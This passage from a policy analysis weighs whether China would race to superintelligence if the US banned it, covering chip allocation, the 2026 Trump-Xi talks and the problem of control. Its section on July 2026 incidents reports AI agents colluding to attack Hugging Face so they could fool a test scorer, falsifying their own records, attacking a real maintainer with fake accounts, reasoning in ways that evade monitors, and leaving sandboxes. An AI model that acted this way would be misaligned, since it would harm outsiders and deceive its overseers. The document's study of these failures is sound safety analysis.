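Liang is confident about the software for Chinese chips and says the bottleneck is how many the factories can make. Investors are helping to pay for more production. A wire story on Stockopedia lists Baidu's chip unit and two large memory makers among the companies heading for the stock market. But a government that wanted only diffusion would support the same factories, so a legislator can't infer Beijing's goal from the chip program.

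How China divides its chips is more revealing. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips. Epoch AI's figures for smuggled chips imply that China as a whole had the equivalent of around two million. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese company devoted to AGI, therefore had roughly 1 percent of the country's AI compute. If Beijing were racing to superintelligence through DeepSeek, it would presumably have given the company a larger share.

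If the Chinese state concentrated the country's chips, it could give one team 25 times DeepSeek's compute without importing any. DeepSeek's compute is equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, which could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. That is six times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar Act. A project with a quarter of China's compute, equivalent to 500,000 H100s, could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in the same time. The chips come from several makers and sit in many places, so the state would have to move them or build new data centers.

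There is little public evidence that such a project already exists in secret. Claims of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI go back to Altman's 2017 pitch to American intelligence officials, and the evidence for them has not improved since. Reuters did report in December 2025 on a secretive state effort that people familiar with it compared to the Manhattan Project, but that effort was to build a machine for making advanced chips. A guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype, which had not yet produced a working chip. The report suggests that Beijing can keep a large technical project quiet for years, and that it has used this ability to address its chip shortage.

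The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argued in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models were all civilian, with few or no military links. Even if that is still true, it is little evidence about what a ministry or the army might be running secretly. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is itself about 65 times DeepSeek's stock of chips, so outsiders can't rule out a hidden project several times the size of DeepSeek.

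A project big enough to surpass the best American models would be harder to hide. Half a million H100s draw about 350 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can spot the buildings and power lines that such a load needs. The project would also need experienced researchers, most of whom currently publish papers or work for companies with public products. A secret effort of that size is possible but unlikely today, though it would become much more plausible if Beijing decided that superintelligence was achievable and valuable.

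### How much safety the companies buy

A company that expects to build something dangerous should be spending on safety, and the older safety record of Chinese companies is weak. Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company to sign the first international safety commitments for frontier developers, in Seoul in May 2024, and it missed the February 2025 deadline to publish the risk framework it had promised. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others signed looser domestic commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, graded seven companies on safety. Only Zhipu and DeepSeek failed, though the highest grade, Anthropic's, was a C+.

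Some practices have improved since. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

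Removing the material during training was a sensible choice for an open-weight model. Anthropic can limit a dangerous model to selected customers or block their requests, but Moonshot loses control of a model as soon as it publishes the weights. Users can often remove a model's trained refusals, but restoring knowledge it never had is harder. Still, a model that scores 81 percent is a very capable hacking tool, and it is publicly available. The change also addresses misuse by people and does little about the risk of people losing control of an AI.

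Zhipu has people review high-risk changes, which is at least relevant to loss of control. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. Like Chinese officials, he is continuing despite his worries.

Chorzempa attributes the modest spending to Chinese companies seeing themselves as fast followers and thinking they can rely on American work on alignment and security. That may be reasonable while the Americans are ahead. If a ban also slowed safety research at American companies, a Chinese company developing more advanced systems would face unfamiliar problems with less experience of its own and less American research to borrow.

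### Why both accounts can be right

All of this could be true even if Beijing and the companies have different goals. The same division exists in the United States, where the White House adviser Krishnan plays down AGI while American companies spend heavily to reach it. China is also less centralized than Americans often assume. American Affairs describes China's AI policy as depending on provinces and cities as well as the central government. A mayor who wants a successful local company may not care whether its founder wants to build AGI or better factory software.

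At the present scale, diffusion and the pursuit of AGI help each other. AI Plus encourages factories and hospitals to use AI, which brings developers customers, and the developers supply the good, cheap models those customers need. The two goals compete only for chips, since a chip serving customers can't train the next model at the same time. Beijing can ignore that conflict as long as DeepSeek uses only 1 percent of the country's compute. A project that needed a quarter of it would take compute from the industries AI Plus is meant to serve, and a senior official would have to approve that.

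Chinese companies can therefore start working toward superintelligence, but they probably can't finish without the state. The state could also stop them fairly easily, and it wouldn't need a new law to make its wishes clear. Zhipu, for example, needs the securities regulator's approval for its planned listing in Shanghai, and DeepSeek is preparing a listing there too.

### What China might do if the Americans stopped

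The evidence so far describes China while American companies are ahead of it. The claim that a ban would hand China the lead depends on what China would do after those companies stopped, when its motives and opportunities would be different.

One reason to expect China to slow down if the United States stopped is that it would have less to fear. The Cairo Review argues that the race is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which each government pushes on because it thinks the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. If Beijing could see that the Americans had stopped, it would no longer have that reason to continue. This would affect the army and the ministries most. It would affect Liang less, because his motives in the leaked record are mostly curiosity, ambition and a belief that AGI would be useful to humanity. But Chinese leaders might suspect that the Americans were continuing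 in secret.

Chinese developers would also have less to copy from American models, though how much this matters is disputed. Chan said in written testimony that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognize genuine innovations in Chinese papers. This suggests that having less to copy would slow Chinese developers without stalling them.

An American slowdown might also make it harder for Chinese developers to raise money. On September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, the business news outlet Yicai ran a headline that shares in two Chinese model developers had plunged. It attributed the fall to new share sales and signals of a slowdown from foreign AI giants. Zhipu had just sold shares at 10% below their market price, which could explain much of the fall. Still, the fall is weak evidence that Chinese investors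 see an American slowdown as bad news for the whole industry, whereas a simple theory of national rivalry would predict that they'd welcome it.

The strongest reason to expect China to continue if American companies stopped is the opportunity this would create. Companies around the world that wanted the best new models would have to buy them from China, and some researchers who had lost their work in California would take jobs in Hangzhou or Beijing. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, says there is almost no gap in talent between the two countries, only in resources, and he wants to show that DeepSeek can catch up with a fraction of the compute. It is hard to imagine him stopping a few months short of matching the best American models because their developers had stopped.

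Prestige would push the same way. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* traces AI Plus back to the 2017 plan, and officials would enjoy announcing that China had taken the lead before that plan's 2030 deadline. But they could announce this if China were level or only slightly ahead, without approaching superintelligence, so prestige explains catching up better than going further.

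Chinese companies would most likely continue at least until they matched the abandoned American frontier, and would keep automating their research. Beijing has shown no wish to prevent this and would gain from it. The third assumption is therefore probably true for a ban at the Act's lower line or a ban on recursive self-improvement. It is much less certain for superintelligence itself, because Chinese leaders would later have to decide to concentrate chips and money on a goal they haven't adopted, despite dangers that their own experts describe.

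### What to watch

That later decision would leave traces. The table lists the most useful signs, with the position in late 2026 as a baseline.

| Indicator | Position in late 2026 | Change that would suggest a push for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of training runs** | DeepSeek's known chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in three months | A run of 10^27 operations or more, about 16 times as large |
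| **Allocation of compute** | Spread among many companies; DeepSeek has about 1 percent | An order moving a tenth or more of the country's compute to one team |
| **State money** | The national AI fund is one of several investors in DeepSeek | State funding that replaces private investors, or a budget in the tens of billions of dollars for one model |
| **Official targets** | Adoption of devices and agents | A target or date for AGI, superintelligence or automated AI research |
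| **Secrecy** | Researchers publish widely, though some companies keep their best models closed | Leading researchers stop publishing, and a well-funded lab stops releasing products |
| **Self-improvement** | People set the goals and review high-risk changes at Zhipu | Models choose the research directions and companies drop human review |

Compute allocation is the most reliable of these signs, because a government that took chips from its own industries would be holding those industries back. Official targets are less reliable because a government can easily publish or omit them. Secrecy is the most likely to cause a false alarm, because Chinese companies have commercial reasons to close their models. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) shows that a larger training run can also have ordinary reasons. Tencent plans a much bigger model next,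 but its researchers described the plan in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit.

Congress would also need somebody to collect this information. Much of it is in satellite images and in Chinese company filings and technical papers, and an American ban would make it more valuable. If a bill stopped American developers without paying for this monitoring, the US government would learn about a Chinese project only after it produced results.

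## Checking words against the US-China talks of 2026

Satellite images and company filings can show what China is building, but negotiations are a better guide to what its government would agree to give up. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November 2026, and they discussed AI each time. They set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about accidents. In the published accounts, neither government asked the other to limit how capable its AI may become.

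Each government writes its own summary of such meetings and chooses what to include. The two sides almost certainly agreed on any point that appears in both summaries, but a point that appears in only one may be true, exaggerated or still under negotiation.

### Beijing in May

The White House's summary of the May meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers trade in detail, listing 200 Boeing aircraft, more than 400 beef facilities and four minerals by name, but it doesn't mention AI. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the leaders did discuss guardrails for AI but signed nothing.

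An assessment from Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with helping to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations was more skeptical after comparing the two governments' summaries. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) found a "mutually useful ambiguity" in which both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine.

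Her finding is a good reason to be careful with the word "agreed" in reports of the later meetings. In May, officials gave details as small as the number of beef facilities but did not mention AI safety, probably because they had nothing to report on it.

### New York and Washington in September

In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning talks on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Their reasoning resembles that of Americans who dismiss Chinese safety talk as a trick by the side that is behind.

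Negotiators met in New York on the weekend before the Washington summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) notes in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that, as of that Sunday, Chinese state media had mentioned only unspecified issues "relating to AI," not the mechanism.

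By the following Saturday, both included the channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" in the seventh of eight outcomes. This is the clearest case in the year's talks of Beijing accepting an American proposal about AI risk. The proposal was easy to accept, because warning a rival about an accident doesn't slow either country's AI development.

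Conditions for going further were unusually good. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei had announced a precautionary slowdown that month and that Sam Altman had also scaled back OpenAI's development. Xi opened the summit by saying the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control." Trump still opposed any slowdown, even though two of the leading American companies were willing to slow down.

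Both governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, but under different names. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence," according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's list has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and doesn't include the term "super intelligence." The two governments can settle on common wording when they want to. In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity," and by September both governments were putting "respect" first.

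The American name for the dialogue is disputed, and it is also misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The dialogue is therefore not evidence that Washington and Beijing are negotiating over superintelligence.

The incident channel, which some people have compared to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, could still be useful. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escaped its operators and broke into Chinese hospital networks. Officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them, and a prompt warning from Washington might stop them from retaliating over an accident. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI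 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Bessent's speech on November 10

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." He also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command."

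Neither government had mentioned testing in its September announcement of the dialogue, and only the American side was describing it now. It is probably the most promising part of the agenda, since a government can't hold back a dangerous model unless it can recognize one. But exchanging testing methods would not oblige anyone to use them, or to stop a model that failed. Tests before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally.

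Bessent said the United States and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

### Shenzhen on November 19

In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more cooperation on AI safety, while Trump argued against rules. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's longer Russian-language account of the meeting repeats it almost word for word. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

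Three days before Xi's request, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. If Beijing raised AI safety only to bargain for chips, Xi might have withheld the subject or complained about the restrictions at the same time, as Chinese officials often do. In Xinhua's record he did neither. This is only modest evidence that the concern is real, because he also asked for each side to "address each other's concerns" on trade, which could well include chips, and nobody outside the room knows what else he said. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved.

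The American account describes a more ambitious agreement. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." Later in the interview, he restated this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both quotations. The first version would rule out a missile defense system that fires on its own, while the second would allow it, and perhaps most autonomous drones as well.

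Xinhua's English record contains neither version. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but Xinhua's record has nothing like them either. It isn't clear who coined that phrase or what the guardrails are.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
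| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| **Using the term "super intelligence"** | Agreed in September | Not in the list of outcomes |
| **Testing models before release** | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | Not in the September list or the English record of Shenzhen |
| **Humans in military decisions** | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Not in the English record of Shenzhen |

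Whether to believe Bessent about the military agreement depends partly on how earlier American claims turned out. Beijing confirmed the incident channel within a week, but it has not confirmed the new name for AI, and its officials still use the old one. Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the broader promise Bessent describes would fit Xi's record. Short official summaries also leave a lot out. Xi probably accepted something close to the milder version. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had yet explained how the agreement would work, and an adviser shouldn't rely on it until Beijing publishes it in its own words.

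Even a firm agreement of this kind would restrict how armies use AI but not how capable the AI could be. A country could build a superintelligence, put it in charge of planning a war, and comply by having an officer approve the first strike. Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the AI race, saying in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

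Both governments had also promised to hold another exchange in the AI dialogue in November. The Korea Times took this to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session by early December, though officials may have met without announcing it.

### Who refused what

The record of the 2026 talks shows no Chinese refusal of joint limits, because nobody offered them. People who say "China won't" slow down often treat such a refusal as an established fact. Of the two leaders, only Trump openly rejected international rules. Beijing did dismiss Silicon Valley's calls to slow down, but those calls came with no promise that Washington would slow down too.

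Xi's calls for coordination don't show that China would accept a limit if Washington offered one. Xi knew that Trump opposed international rules, so he could call for coordination without much risk that Trump would ask him for a major concession. Trump's refusals therefore make Xi's offers harder to interpret. "Coordination" could also mean almost anything from an annual conference to foreign inspectors in Chinese data centers.

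The talks should change people's minds only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a legislator thought in April that there was a 20 percent chance China would accept a verified limit on AI if the United States did too. The chance that China would then behave as it has since might be 95 percent if it was willing to accept the limit and 80 percent if it wasn't, because even an unwilling China gives up little by agreeing to a dialogue and a warning channel. The legislator should then raise the estimate from 20 percent to about 23 percent.

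An actual offer would be much more informative. If a willing China had a 70 percent chance of accepting a specific limit with inspections, and an unwilling China had a 10 percent chance of accepting while planning to cheat, acceptance would raise the probability that China is willing from the same 20 percent to 64 percent, and refusal would lower it to 8 percent. American companies would lose nothing while the offer was pending, since the limit would bind them only if China agreed.

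A suitable offer could be narrower than a ban on superintelligence. Washington could start with the scientists' 2024 red line against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. It could also propose that each government tell the other about training runs above a certain size. Beijing might drag out the talks or demand chips before answering, but Washington would learn something from either response.

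The talks are even weaker evidence of what China would do under the Sanders-Casar Act. A government could sincerely want a mutual limit and still take advantage of a rival that stopped on its own, so even strong evidence that China would sign a treaty wouldn't show that a unilateral ban is safe.

### Could the talks grow into limits?

Analysts disagree about whether such a limited dialogue could lead to anything stronger. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow." The analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

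The incident channel and the comparison of tests could plausibly lead to limits on development. Officials have to decide which kinds of AI behavior are serious enough to report through the channel, and how to measure that behavior when they compare tests. A limit on dangerous systems would need both a definition and a measurement, and the two governments would already have worked on them together.

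Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, is more doubtful. She told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together." If she is right, more meetings won't be enough, because the obstacle is what the governments want rather than how well they understand each other. A shared limit would let China catch up with the United States, and Bessent describes the American lead as a defense, so Washington would have to change its aim before it could offer one.

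The record so far fits Kreps's view better. Between May and November, the two governments went from having nothing in writing to having a warning channel with no published rules. At that rate, a verified limit on training is years away, while most estimates of the American lead are in months. But diplomacy doesn't move at a steady rate. Beijing publicly adopted the notification mechanism in less than a week, and a serious accident could make both governments want much more. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also cautions, in the rest of its headline, against counting them out.

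Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce to settle. A published list of the incidents each side must report would be modest progress on AI, as would a Chinese text that includes the military agreement. A proposal from either leader to cap training runs or restrict self-improving systems would matter much more, because it would be the first real test of whether the other would refuse.

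## Asking whether the winner could control superintelligence

If neither leader makes such a proposal, an adviser has to consider that China might continue alone after an American ban and eventually build superintelligence. Beijing would gain lasting power only if the system did what Beijing wanted. The first half of the fourth assumption is that it would, and opponents of a ban seldom argue for this.

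### What the claim needs

If nobody can control a superintelligence, China would gain nothing by building one first, because the system would overpower or kill the Chinese along with everyone else. Fear of Chinese dominance would then be no reason to oppose a ban.

If the builder can control a superintelligence, a Chinese one could design weapons, break into networks and plan campaigns for Beijing, and the lead might well be decisive. The claim that a ban would hand China lasting power applies only to this second case.

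People who talk about the race often don't ask whether China could keep control of a superintelligence. The chance that China gains lasting dominance through one can't be higher than the chance that it could keep control of it. This doesn't refute the claim, because even a fair chance of control would make Chinese dominance worth worrying about.

The two cases also overlap a little. A system might obey for a year, long enough to win a war, and then stop obeying.

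Even if superintelligence would be very difficult to control, there is an argument against a ban. If American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, a law that stops only the Americans leaves the work to the more careless builder. This is a serious argument, but it concerns accidents rather than Chinese power. It also holds only if the American builder succeeds first and then prevents China from building its own system. Otherwise, the more careless builder's system still arrives, somewhat later.

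### What AI agents did in July 2026

The best evidence on control comes from two incidents in July 2026 that began as tests of hacking skill. In the larger one, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, study the records at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to write to one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

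The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped its data would show them how the test's automated scorer worked. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its programs were impossible to break into in the way the instructions required, and agents stuck with these tasks looked for ways to fool the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results, because the information would help the group. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, even though they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

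Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All of these were small trials, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

Some facts make the incident less alarming. The agents' reasoning was about passing a test, not gaining power. About 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual hacking safeguards. Other facts make the incident more alarming. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although the same model had taken part in the attack. One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack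 surprised me* and says it might be the last one.

The second incident happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organizations unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used the company's Mythos 5. In the worst, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*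 (2026).

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. The institute tested this by replaying the moment before the attack in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue its task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it usually stopped, but it still attacked in three replays out of 25.

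All six other models in the replays except Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also often attacked after acknowledging, when asked, that a real person would suffer.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning." They listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. Every one that the models used supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, which would have made the attack acceptable. This matters for control because developers rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behavior. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident because the reasoning made the conduct look legitimate.

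The institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them to see how common the behavior was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
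| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it judged an attack to be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly refrained because an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model that reasoned as GPT-5.5 did might have attacked.

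Such incidents seem to be very rare across Anthropic's own testing and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from that work, which found four cases of Claude models getting into outsiders' systems and nothing else as serious. All four came from tests by one partner company. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The rate is about one in 120 million transcripts, but in most of them the model had no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. In the British challenge, where it had both, Mythos 5 went beyond what it was allowed to do in about one run in five. The British result is the better warning about a superintelligence, which would have opportunities all the time.

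### Whether newer models are safer or better at spotting tests

Anthropic's later models did much better. In November it released Mythos 5.2, the version of its top model for approved cybersecurity and biomedical users, with looser safeguards than the public version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company tested its models in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

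Taken at face value, a twelvefold fall within months is the best evidence so far that developers can solve the control problem. But the newer models are also more likely to suspect they are being tested. In the 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports 96 percent for an early version of Mythos 5.2. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether Anthropic's newer models attack less because they are better aligned or because they recognize the test.

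Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs of this awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a model's internal awareness of a test appeared to shape one of its choices in 43 percent of test conversations for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema fairly criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much this changes the results, or in which direction. If Mythos 5.2 behaves well partly because it thinks it is being watched, 3.1 percent is too low an estimate of how often it would cross the line unobserved.

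A model can also look worse than it is when it suspects that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 percent of the British simulations that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have made some of its attacks because it thought it was playing a game. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take bad behavior in a simulation seriously, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling that person simulated.

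In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low," up from "very low," citing uncertainty after the year's incidents. The company has kept that rating for its models since.

### From today's models to superintelligence

None of these models is close to superintelligence. METR (2026) thinks Mythos 5.2 probably can't fully automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers."

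The July incidents show that present training methods can produce a capable system that knows what its operators forbid, can say so when asked, and does it anyway. They also show that separate agents can work together without human instruction. They can't show how likely a superintelligence would be to escape, because that depends on training and control methods that nobody has invented yet.

People extrapolate to both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. A pessimist can point out that models stayed under control in 2026 partly because their abilities were limited. Mythos 5 mostly gave up when it met practical obstacles, and the British security team caught it because it left traces. A superintelligence would meet fewer obstacles and could leave fewer traces. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempted attacks rose with capability, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and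 32 percent for Astra.

An optimist can answer that developers found these failures, studied them and released better-behaved models within months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

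He may be right about the next few generations of models. Superintelligence is harder to control, because researchers would have to trust methods they had developed on systems they could still outwit. The British institute could replay Mythos 5's attack as often as it liked, but if a superintelligence escaped, researchers would probably not get a second chance to contain it.

On present evidence, it would therefore be unreasonable to assume that the winner of a race would control the superintelligence it built, and nearly as unreasonable to assume that control is impossible. This is because a Chinese superintelligence might be years away, and its builders would have whatever control methods existed by then.

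### How the case for racing turns against itself

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2024), is the most systematic treatment of the dilemma. They grant two assumptions behind the case for racing and examine what else follows from them, without trying to show that superintelligence is dangerous in itself. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

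For the first assumption to hold, the leap in capability would have to be so fast that rivals couldn't keep up through gradual progress of their own. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities isn't at anybody's mercy.

If a superintelligence could do all that, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, with hackers, conventional missiles or perhaps even small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leading country to avoid an attack. Its rival might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no one to race. The project might stay secret, but it would be too large to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Tight security doesn't help much either, because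 a rival that can't keep up by stealing the work has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that someone who expects superintelligence to bring a sudden, decisive advantage should be more afraid of losing control of it than someone who expects slow progress and a modest advantage. A system that could overpower every army on Earth would be the worst thing to lose control of, and the sudden leap that put it beyond the reach of rivals would also leave its builders the least time to adapt their safeguards. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

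The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe applies even if the winner has perfect control of its superintelligence. The few people in charge of the system, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress and the courts as over China, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. They discuss the United States in most detail, but they see this danger for any state that builds a superintelligence. Whoever ran a Chinese superintelligence would be a threat to the Party leadership, which might make Xi hesitate to let anybody build one.

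Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a "trust dilemma," in which each would prefer that both hold back and would race only if it expected the other to race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Inspections would not have to be perfect, because neither side would want to cheat unless it thought the other was cheating.

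This is a very good argument against a crash program like the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024. It is a much weaker argument for a unilateral ban, because in a trust dilemma holding back is the better choice only when the other side holds back too. If China would keep pursuing superintelligence regardless of what Congress did, an opponent of the Sanders-Casar Act could cite *The Manhattan Trap*.

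A unilateral ban could also make dominance less dangerous to pursue. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country could gain a decisive advantage through slow progress if it developed superintelligence unimpeded, but they think this unlikely because others would keep pace. A lasting American ban would remove the competitor best able to do so. China could then move slowly, test more and fix problems as they appeared. The ban could therefore make a Chinese superintelligence safer and lasting Chinese dominance more plausible, which is awkward for both sides of the debate. This outcome would depend on Congress leaving the ban in place as China drew ahead, and on Washington not interfering in other ways.

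### Sabotage as a deterrent

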